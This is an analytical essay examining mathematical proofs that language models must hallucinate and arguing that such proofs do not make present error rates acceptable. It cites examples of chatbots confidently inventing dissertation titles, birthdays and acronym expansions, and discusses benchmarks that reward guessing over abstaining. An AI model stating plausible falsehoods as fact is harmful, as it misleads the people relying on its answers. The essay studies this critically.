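# Why the impossibility of zero hallucination does not make current error rates acceptable

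## The argument from inevitability and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting which words come next in a large body of text. Some of their statements are false but read much like the true ones, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Since 2024, researchers have argued in several mathematical papers that language models of certain kinds must produce some hallucinations, but this would not by itself excuse the errors of present systems.

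*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of such errors. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, at the time a leading openly released model, for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but only if the model knew them. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn. The team also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001. All three invented titles belong to roughly the right field, so a reader who did not already know the answer would have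 little reason to doubt any of them.

Newer models do the same on other questions. In November 2025 the same researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). One answer named a non-existent investment fund and gave it a stock exchange listing.

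A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as true. This excludes gibberish and fiction that a user has asked for. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a broader definition that counts any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that not every kind of error should be called a hallucination. The choice of definition matters because a theorem about all errors and a measurement of plausible falsehoods may not be about the same thing.

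The argument from inevitability is short enough to set out in full:

The argument from inevitability is that no language model can have an error rate of zero, so the error rate of current language models is acceptable.

The premise is widely accepted. Kalai and colleagues cite articles in *Nature* and *Scientific American*, along with the paper by Xu's group, as examples of the view that hallucinations are inevitable. They reject that view, as does OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of their paper, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. But even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

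The fact that no model can reach zero hallucination can't show that a particular error rate is acceptable, because it is equally true whatever the rate is. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of them, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26%. If the impossibility of reaching zero made a rate acceptable, it would make both of these rates acceptable, as well as a rate of 100%.

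The argument needs three more steps. The first is to show that unavoidable errors account for all, or at least most, of the errors that occur. The second is to show that what a proof establishes about an idealised model also applies to the product people use. The third is to show that unavoidable errors are acceptable. With all three steps, the argument would be a decent one. Without them, the present error rate may still be acceptable, for instance because the tool is useful enough to outweigh its mistakes, but that justification doesn't depend on the theorem.

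### From "some errors" to "this many errors"

The error rate is the share of all a system's responses that are false. Kalai and colleagues count a long response, such as a biography, as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. They acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for such responses.

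An error rate for "all responses" also depends on whether abstentions count as responses. A model abstains when it gives a response such as "I don't know" instead of an answer, and its coverage is the share of questions it answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%, so their coverage was 48% and 99%. The two models gave almost the same share of correct answers (22% and 24%), so nearly all of the difference between their error rates of 26% and 75% comes from questions that one model declined and the other got wrong. As a share of the answers actually given, the error rates are about 54% and 76%, which is a much narrower gap. The rate over all questions is useful to someone who wants to know how often a reply contains a falsehood, while the rate over answers given is useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have.

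Abstention is not always clear-cut either. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the subject, describes it as a spectrum with partial abstentions in the middle, where a model writes that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. The measured error rate depends on how graders classify these responses.

The comparison needs three more terms. The floor is the lowest error rate that a theorem allows, and it holds only under that theorem's conditions. The observed rate is the error rate measured for a specific system, task and date. The gap is the observed rate minus the floor for the same kind of system and task.

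Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theorem sets a floor of 2% for some kind of system and task, and that a system of that kind has an observed rate of 12%. Out of a million answers, 120,000 are wrong. The theorem accounts for 20,000 of those errors, since no system that meets its conditions could make fewer. It does not excuse the other 100,000, which make up the gap of ten percentage points between the floor and the observed rate.

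A floor of 2% rules out lower error rates, but it doesn't show that anybody can build a system that reaches 2%. The best achievable rate might be 7%, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. The gap therefore shouldn't be read as the number of errors that engineers could remove right away. Separate evidence is needed to show whether any part of it is avoidable.

A lower bound can also be true but uninformative. "At least one person in this city is ill" is true both on an ordinary day and during an epidemic, so it can't help a health official decide whether the current number of patients is normal. The bare claim that language models must sometimes err has the same limitation. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) note that any model which gives every possible string of text some positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability. This follows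 immediately, and it is compatible with one hallucination in a billion responses. They conclude that the rate is what needs to be worked out.

A numerical bound can still be of little use for some kinds of fact. The floor that Kalai and his co-authors derive depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. The names of capital cities appear many times, so Kalai and colleagues call the bound "uninformative" for capitals, which models rarely get wrong anyway. References to books and articles are a harder case for anyone defending current error rates. Kalai and Vempala reason that authors and institutions publicise their work in many places, so most references should appear in the training text more than once, and the theorem then gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. The floor for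 such errors is plausibly close to zero, which would put nearly all of the observed rate in the gap above it. A dissertation title may well belong in this group too, although how often Kalai's appears in the three chatbots' training text is unknown.

### From the model in a proof to the product

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers, including whether it admits ignorance. People use post-trained models, often with extras such as web search. The theorems that give a numerical minimum for the error rate are mainly about base models, and they depend on a property called calibration.

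Calibration is agreement between the probabilities that a model assigns and the frequencies that occur. The standard example, which goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless, for example by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

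Calibration can cause a text predictor to state falsehoods. Real documents contain many obscure birthdays, so a well-calibrated base model will produce them about as often as real documents do. If its training data didn't include the right date for the person in question, 364 of the 365 dates it could give are wrong. This is only the intuition behind the proofs, but it shows why the result assumes a model that behaves like a good predictor. Without that assumption, the errors are avoidable. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful program that doesn't hallucinate either, which looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The premise of the argument from inevitability, as usually stated, is therefore too strong and needs to specify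 which models it covers.

Commercial chatbots may not meet the condition in that clause. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", because post-training can lower the hallucination rate at the cost of calibration. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (a form of post-training) and less so afterwards. Their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, so this evidence is suggestive rather than decisive.

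The idealisation can also help the defender, however. Kalai and Vempala assume training text free of falsehoods, at most one arbitrary fact per document, and a model that generates text without being asked a question. Actual training text is full of mistakes, and users ask about things it never covered. Both differences could push a real base model's hallucination rate above the theoretical floor. A floor from one of these proofs may therefore be too low for a real base model and still not limit the chatbot built from it. Which of these matters more depends on the product.

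The theorem from Xu's group covers every computable language model, including commercial chatbots, whatever the architecture, training data or prompting. But it sets no error rate, so it does not supply the first step. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small even though the theorem stands. A defender of present error rates would want a result as general as Xu's that also gives a number as definite as Kalai and Vempala's, but neither paper provides both.

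### From "unavoidable" to "acceptable"

If the first two steps succeed and show that a deployed chatbot's floor and observed rate are both 12%, the remaining question is whether 12% is acceptable.

If no system can get below 12% on that task, it more or less follows that the developer can't fairly be blamed for failing to do so. But "acceptable" usually means more than "nobody is to blame". It means that people can reasonably rely on the system for a certain use, and a proof that its errors are unavoidable can count against that. Suppose it were proved that any app for identifying wild mushrooms must mistake at least 2% of poisonous ones for edible ones. The sensible response would be to stop using the app to decide which mushrooms to eat. A developer who can't lower the rate can still restrict what the app is used for, have it abstain on doubtful specimens, or not release it.

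Avoidable errors can also be tolerable. Somebody who wants twenty ideas for a team name loses nothing if three of them rest on a false etymology, and might not pay extra to remove the mistakes. Whether an error is acceptable depends on its consequences, which no theorem about language models measures. Kalai and colleagues make a similar contrast between a made-up acronym and a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases.

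## Proofs from computability: errors must exist, but how often is left open

Computability theory studies what computer programs can work out, however much time and memory they have. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli use it to argue that no language model can be free of errors. Their main tool is diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers.

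### A truth built to defeat every model

Truth in the real world is hard to define formally, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified world where a function called the ground truth assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model is a program that also returns an output for every input. It learns from a stream of inputs paired with their correct outputs, and training can use any finite number of these pairs. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output is wrong for even one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

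The proof starts with a list of models. The list can be infinite, but a program must be able to generate it (mathematicians call such a set computably enumerable). A model changes as it trains, so each stage of its training has its own entry. The proof also lists all possible inputs, for example from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length. The two lists form a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and each cell holds that model's output for that input.

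The last step is to choose the ground truth. The correct answer to question 1 can be anything except model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 can be anything except model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Here is a made-up example in which every answer is a whole number:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **2** | 9 |
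| Model 3 | 5 | 8 | **6** |
| Correct answer, Theorem 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Correct answer, Theorem 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

In the row for Theorem 1, each correct answer is one more than the bold number above it. Model 1 gets question 3 right, and models 2 and 3 get question 1 right, but every model is wrong at least once. A longer list doesn't change this, because model 500 is wrong on question 500.

In the general version, Theorem 1, any computably enumerable set of models has a computable ground truth on which all of them hallucinate. Xu's group applies this to all existing language models at once, because these models run in polynomial time (their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) and a single list can contain all such programs.

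The paper itself raises the objection that one wrong answer per model seems negligible, and it responds with Theorem 2. The correct answer to each question must now differ from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list, so in the bottom row of the table it is one more than the largest of those answers. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 from question 2 onwards, and model 3 from question 3 onwards, so every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

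Theorem 3 applies the earlier theorems to any single computable model, whether or not it runs in polynomial time, by treating the model as a list of length one. For each such model, there is a computable ground truth on which it hallucinates on infinitely many inputs, so no model can make itself error-free on every possible ground truth by checking its own answers.

Theorem 3 proves that for each model there is some ground truth on which it errs, which is different from proving that every model errs on the actual ground truth. The ground truth in Theorem 1 is computable, so some program outside the theorem's list answers every question correctly. An appendix to the same paper also proves that for any computably enumerable family of ground truths, there is a model that can learn any member of the family without error from a finite number of examples.

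The weakest step in Xu and colleagues' argument is the move from their formal world to ours, which they justify by arguing that the formal world is part of the real one. Their proof defines the truth by what the models answer, but facts such as the capital of Australia or the safe dose of a drug don't depend on what models answer. The contrivance is easiest to see in their Theorem 4, which is about learning an ordering, such as a ranking of films. After each round of training, the model has to compare two films it hasn't seen before. The proof takes the model's answer and then ranks the two films the other way round, so any answer would be wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* describes such results as assuming infinite input spaces and adversarial environments.

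The theorems also cover fewer products than "all computable models" suggests. Xu's group writes that Theorem 3 does not apply to models with outside sources of knowledge, such as search engines and databases, because such models get information about the truth from more than training examples. Many chatbots now have access to such sources.

### Errors that the theorems don't explain

The paper also reports experiments that Xu and colleagues ran between December 2023 and May 2024 on five models from the Llama and GPT families. In one, the models had to list every string of a given length made up of the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model that runs in polynomial time must fail at some length. All five had failed by length seven, where the full answer has 128 strings and 896 characters. That is far less than the models could handle in a single conversation,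 and a few lines of code would print it instantly. The theory doesn't explain why the models failed at such a short length.

In another test, Xu and colleagues gave the models a few examples and then asked for the fifth character of a longer string. They chose this task because, according to their own positive theorem, some language model can learn it without error. A model passed if it got all five test strings right in any one of three runs, but all five models failed on strings of 256 characters or more. The impossibility theorem does not explain these errors, since the lowest possible error rate on this task was zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training text had too few examples of counting, or that the models "have not achieved the theoretical limits of their abilities". The models are old, so the results are weak evidence about today's error rates.

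### The halting problem and questions without a good answer

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and from problems that no program can solve in general. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops.

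Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a program H could do this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong either way. A language model is also a program, so there must be questions of this kind that it gets wrong or fails to answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, by Atsushi Suzuki, Yulan He and colleagues, points out that this is the diagonal argument again.

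Banerjee and colleagues conclude that every stage of a language model's work, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. They add that better architectures, better data and fact-checking cannot eliminate them. This conclusion doesn't specify how often hallucinations must occur. A model also doesn't have to say something false when a problem is unsolvable. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. A model asked whether it is true can correctly reply that the axioms don't settle it.

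Several papers from 2025 extend the diagonal argument. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies it to models whose outputs are partly random. Every model on a list has at least one input for which the probability of a wrong output exceeds a set threshold. This is the probability of an error given that input, and it doesn't depend on how often anyone enters it. The paper's practical example is a request for a grammatically correct sentence that the model cannot generate. A person couldn't meet the equivalent request either. The paper counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task, although refusing seems like the right response.

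*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the theorems and infers from the version about failure on infinitely many inputs that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The construction for Theorem 2 gives this some support, because each model in it fails on every input after a certain point. But the theorem is about how many inputs a model fails on, while "pervasive" suggests that failures happen often.

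Other impossibility proofs are about detecting hallucinations. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* shows that detection is equivalent to a classic learning problem, in which a learner sees sentences from an unknown language and must identify which language in a given collection they come from. This is impossible for most collections, so detection is too, although an imperfect detector could still catch nearly all errors. The result applies to detectors that learn only from correct statements, and the paper separately considers detectors that also learn from false statements labelled as false.

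### How many inputs fail and how probable failure is

In the main reply to Xu's theorems, Suzuki and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that it explains any practical problem. They also prove a stronger version, in which a single ground truth differs from the output of every computable model on at least one input, so no program can compute it.

Their setting allows a question to have several acceptable answers. They then take into account how likely each question is. If S is a question drawn at random from the questions people ask, the hallucination probability of a model is

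Pr(the model's answer to S is not an acceptable answer to S).

This is an error rate in the ordinary sense, where a common question counts for more than a rare one. Xu and colleagues do not use such weights in their theorems. They list measuring hallucination risk on real-world problems as an open question, and suggest that probabilistic methods could help.

A set can be infinite and still have a very small probability. For example, we can assign the number 1 a probability of 1/2, the number 2 a probability of 1/4, and each positive integer i a probability of (1/2)^i, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers above m then have a total probability of (1/2)^m. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of drawing one of them is less than one in a million.

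The same weights can be put on the questions in Theorem 2. Model 21 is certain to be wrong on the infinitely many questions from question 21 onwards, but it may be right on the first 20, which would make its error rate less than one in a million. The theorem is compatible with that error rate and with that of Model 1 in the same table, which is wrong on every question.

These theorems allow an error rate as close to zero as anyone likes. The rate can be exactly zero if people only ever ask a finite number of different questions, because all the guaranteed errors may fall on questions that nobody asks. The theorems therefore account for none of o4-mini's 75% error rate on SimpleQA, though another theorem might account for some of it.

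### A model that memorises everything

The example with the numbers shows that a low hallucination probability is consistent with infinitely many errors, but not that any training method would achieve a low probability. Suzuki's group proves in Theorem 21 of their paper that a single training method can do so for every ground truth and every distribution of questions. Given enough good training data, the method brings the hallucination probability below any chosen threshold above zero, with any chosen degree of confidence short of certainty.

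In good training data, the questions must be independent random draws from the same distribution as users' questions, and every answer must be acceptable. The amount of data needed depends on that distribution. Someone who also knows roughly how long questions tend to be can calculate a sufficient amount in advance. Otherwise a sufficient amount exists, but nobody can say beforehand how large it is.

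Suzuki and colleagues call the training method the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer. When a user asks a question, it returns the stored answer if there is one and a blank otherwise.

This works because we can choose a length that users' questions rarely exceed, and there are only finitely many possible questions up to that length. With enough random draws, the training data will almost certainly include all of them except some so rare that their combined probability is tiny. The memoriser then fails only on questions that are too long or too rare to have turned up. There are infinitely many of these, as the diagonal theorem requires, but users hardly ever ask them. The method works even if the truth isn't computable, because it only looks up a finite number of stored answers.

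Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause practical trouble, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not an "innate" limit derived from diagonal arguments. This seems right as a reply to those arguments, but it doesn't exclude other kinds of limits. Suzuki and colleagues say their paper doesn't cover the setting of Kalai and Vempala's statistical theorem.

They acknowledge that mathematics cannot settle whether a very small probability of error is negligible in practice. They support their view with a comparison to Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of data compression. If a biased coin lands heads 10% of the time, there are 2^n possible records of n tosses. When n is large, nearly all of the probability belongs to roughly 2^(0.47n) of them, those in which about a tenth of the tosses are heads. An engineer can give short codes only to these records and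 so use a little over 0.47 bits per toss instead of one. The records without a code vastly outnumber those with one, but engineers accept the loss because such records almost never occur.

The comparison with data compression fairly illustrates that the number of failures matters less than their probability, but it is less reassuring about hallucinations in general. A compression program can check whether a record has a code and report a failure if it doesn't, whereas someone reading a false answer usually gets no warning. The engineer's loss is also negligible because its probability is tiny, so the comparison doesn't help defend an error rate of 26% or 75%.

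### What "I don't know" and a lack of data do to the results

Both groups' theorems depend on how a reply of "I don't know" counts. Under the definition used by Xu's group, it is an error because it differs from the correct string. Their paper's discussion is more lenient, limiting the conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. In the setting used by Suzuki's group, a model that always says "I don't know" has a hallucination probability of exactly zero if that reply is acceptable for every question. Their inevitability theorem therefore requires a ground truth under which the reply is unacceptable for some questions.

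If only plausible false statements count as hallucinations, the memoriser in Theorem 21 has a hallucination rate of zero even after a single training example, because its data contains only acceptable answers and it returns a blank when it has nothing stored. Under this definition, the enormous quantity of data in the theorem only increases the number of questions the memoriser can answer.

Imamura (2026) studies this loss of answers in a newer paper, *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*. He asks how many yes-or-no questions a system can answer without ever hallucinating, if it is allowed to abstain and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

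Imamura's proof uses pairs of sets that no program can separate. For a consistent formal theory of arithmetic, one set contains the statements the theory proves and the other contains those it refutes. No program can answer "yes" to everything in the first set and "no" to everything in the second, however it answers the statements in neither set. A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. In simpler areas of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Imamura adds that this possibility does not establish whether a deployed language model will do so, and that his theorem does not estimate real hallucination rates.

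The positive result of Suzuki's group requires an impractical amount of data. Suppose an alphabet has only 27 symbols and just over 99.5% of questions have at most 17 characters, the length of "What is language?". To guarantee a hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence, their formula requires about 7 × 10^29 training examples. Xu and colleagues say large language models are usually trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), on the order of 10^12. Each character added to the length limit multiplies the requirement by roughly 27. The answers in the training data must also be free of errors, although Suzuki's group says the argument essentially still holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. The theorem therefore shows that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate, but it does not show that present errors are easy to remove.

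Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a cleverer training method wouldn't help unless it could assume something about the truth. When the amount of data is below a threshold, which also grows exponentially with the length of the questions, for every training method there is some ground truth and some distribution of questions on which its expected hallucination probability is at least one half. This is probably the most useful result in either paper for a defender of current error rates, because it gives a number and applies to realistic amounts of data.

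But that number applies to the worst case, where the answers a model has seen reveal nothing about the answers it hasn't. Most subjects aren't like this. A model that has learned to add, for example, doesn't need to have seen every sum. Suzuki's group takes its own result as a reason to build theories that use the regularities of natural language. Some facts do come close to the worst case, though. Memorising a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model guess the next person's.

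## Statistical proofs: a numerical floor for facts seen once in training

Birthdays are also the standard example in a second group of proofs, which come from statistics and do give a numerical floor. These proofs start from the fact that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact its training text never mentions. To turn this into an error rate, we need to know how often such facts come up. They can't be counted directly because they are missing from the text, but we can estimate their frequency with a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while working on German ciphers during the Second World War.

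### Estimating how much the training text leaves out

Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Ann's birthday, three give Ben's, and Carla's, David's and Emma's appear once each. Three of the ten statements give a fact that appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 3/10. This means an eleventh statement from the same source would have a roughly 30% chance of giving a birthday not among the first ten.

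To see why, we can remove one of the ten statements at random and check whether the other nine still contain the same fact. They do if the statement was about Ann or Ben, but not if it was about Carla, David or Emma, which has a three in ten chance of happening. The removed statement stands in for the next one from the source, so its chance of being new to the other nine is a good estimate of the chance that the eleventh will be new to the first ten.

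This estimate is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. It is the number of facts that appear once divided by the total number of statements, including repeats. In the example, three of the five different facts (60%) appear once, but the singleton rate is three out of ten statements, or 30%. The singleton rate can therefore be low even when most of the different facts in a text appear only once, if a few popular facts account for most of the statements.

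Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai and Vempala use a guarantee that holds for any source of independent statements. With a million statements, it puts the estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value, with 99% confidence. With ten statements, the guaranteed margin is more than 100 percentage points.

A larger training text doesn't necessarily have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the data set grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, and much of what remains, such as minutes of public meetings, contains unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

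### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false, such as the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction, because people often write sentences like this. But if the same model generates such sentences by itself, it will invent people and lunches, and nearly all of its statements will be false.

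Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to an idealised world. The training text contains no falsehoods, each document has at most one factoid, and there are no prompts. The documents are drawn independently from a source that never changes. False factoids greatly outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no clue about which of the factoids it doesn't mention are true, so all of these are equally likely to be true. They call this last condition regularity.

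Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last term allows for sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate. The third term allows for lucky guesses, and its factor of 300 comes from the demand for 99% confidence (for 90% it would be 30).

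To calculate miscalibration, we group the factoids by how likely the model is to generate them, then compare each group's share of the model's output with its share of real text. If the shares match in every group, miscalibration is zero. A model that only repeated the five birthdays from the earlier example would never generate any other birthdays, which make up about 30% of real statements, so its miscalibration would be at least about 30%. This cancels the monofact rate and leaves no floor, which is correct because the model never states a falsehood.

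Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the factoids in a million documents appear only once, that false factoids outnumber true ones by a million to one, and that the model is perfectly calibrated. The third term is then 0.03% and the last is 0.7%, so the floor is about 49.3%.

The proof has three steps. First, factoids missing from the training text will make up a share of future real statements about equal to the monofact rate. Second, a calibrated model has to generate these missing factoids at about the same rate. It could shift only a little of their probability to the facts in its training text, by treating some of both as equally likely, because those facts are so few by comparison. Third, nearly all the missing factoids are false and the model has no way to identify the true ones, so nearly all of this output is false.

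The theorem is weak for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is therefore 300/364, or about 82%, so a monofact rate of 20% gives no floor at this level of confidence. Birthdays also don't quite meet the regularity condition, since a person whose birthday appears in the text can't have another one. Kalai and Vempala allow for such exclusions, but allowing for them makes the third term even larger.

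Kalai and Vempala also prove that no floor much above the monofact rate can hold for all calibrated models. Their proof describes an algorithm that memorises the facts in the training text. In the example with ten statements, it would generate one of the five known birthdays 70% of the time, each equally likely, and a random unlisted birthday the other 30%. With high probability it is close to perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is never above the monofact rate. If a calibrated base model errs much more often than that on such facts, calibration doesn't explain the excess. They concede that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model, so it doesn't show how to build a useful system with the same error rate.

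The one-off facts are never among the algorithm's errors, because it has memorised the birthdays of Carla, David and Emma along with the rest. Its errors are all statements that don't appear in the training text, which can include wrong dates for these three people. The one-off facts serve only to estimate how often real text contains something new.

An uncalibrated model can score well in training without hallucinating much. Kalai and Vempala imagine one that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary language model the rest of the time. It hallucinates in fewer than 1% of its outputs. Its log-loss, the measure that training minimises, rises by less than seven bits per document, which is very little for a long document. This is partly why they warn that the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable.

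The theorem also leaves out prompts, which could raise or lower the error rate. A prompt that asks for the names of the 15 elves of San Salami has no true completion, so it encourages the model to invent one. But if a prompt already contains the relevant facts, the model doesn't need to hallucinate them.

### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and abstentions in a September 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They link generating false statements to a more familiar machine learning problem, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. The theorem numbers below are from the *Nature* version.

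In this sorting test, half of the examples are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text. The other half are false statements picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take the test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the set of plausible false statements and |E| is their number, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. The share of examples that it sorts wrongly is its misclassification rate. Theorem 1 relates this to the model's error rate, err:

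err ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, we take all the statements that the model accepts and compare their share of the model's output with their share of real text. The difference between the two is δ.

For example, the training text might not include the birthday of a person named Zoe. There are 365 possible statements about it, one true and 364 false. A base model with no information about Zoe gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true statement, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is less than a thousandth of a percentage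 point higher.

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the mistakes are false statements that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements that the model rejects. Suppose they make up 40% of real text, and so 20% of the test. If the model is calibrated, 40% of its own output must also fall below the threshold. Very little of this output can be true, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 40% is therefore false, which is again about twice the 20% share of mistakes in the test. The two correction terms in the theorem account for the few true statements and any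 mismatch in calibration.

This result holds for any language model trained on text that contains no falsehoods, whether or not the facts are arbitrary. In a December 2025 talk, Vempala said roughly that a model will hallucinate if it can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. He added that this can't be quite right, since a model could answer "I don't know" every time.

The term δ resolves the difficulty. Suppose "I don't know" counts as a valid reply about Zoe, but real text always gives a date. A model that always abstains puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in real text. Its δ is therefore 1, and the theorem sets no floor for the model.

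Training should give base models a small δ. Suppose the statements that a model accepts make up 60% of its output but only 50% of real text. Reducing all their probabilities by the same factor, and raising the others to compensate, would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes under this rescaling. No such improvement remains once training reaches even a local optimum, so δ should be close to zero. The argument is about predicting new text from the same source, so it might not hold for a model that has merely memorised its training text.

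A small δ is a modest requirement. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero, even if it has learned nothing about the language. The requirement also concerns a single threshold, whereas common measures of calibration combine many.

### The floor for birthdays

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts. Each question has a list of possible answers, and chance alone determines which one is correct, independently of all the other questions. The training text contains N examples, and each consists of a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model for which

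err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Answers that don't appear in the training text can't influence training, so the proof can treat them as if they were picked at random after training ends. Suppose the trained model accepts 73 of the 365 possible dates, or 20%, for a person whose date is missing from the text. It will then reject the true date 80% of the time and accept 20% of the false ones. Half the test items are true and half are false, so the misclassification rate is 50% on average, and it would be the same for any other number of accepted dates. The factor of two from Theorem 1 turns this into an error rate near 100% on questions that call for an answer but whose answer is missing from the training text. The singleton rate estimates how often those questions come up.

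Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. There are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. With 100 million training examples, the third term is about 1.5%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18.0%.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, again with a probability of at least 99%. This comes to about 20.1% in the same example. The algorithm memorises the answers in the training text. For any other question, it abstains as often as real text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. The results depend on the number of training examples as follows:

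| Training examples | Floor from Theorem 3 | Highest error rate of the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The floor for a million examples is low because the proof makes a large allowance for sampling error. It is not evidence that a calibrated model could get its error rate down to 7.7%. With fewer than about 325,000 examples, the formula gives no floor.

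The algorithm's error rate limits how much error can be called inevitable. Suppose a calibrated base model in this setting, with 100 million examples, gave false birthdays in 40% of its responses. The theorem could account for 18 of those 40 percentage points, or perhaps 20 if someone improved the proof. The other 20 or so would be avoidable without losing calibration, because the algorithm avoids them.

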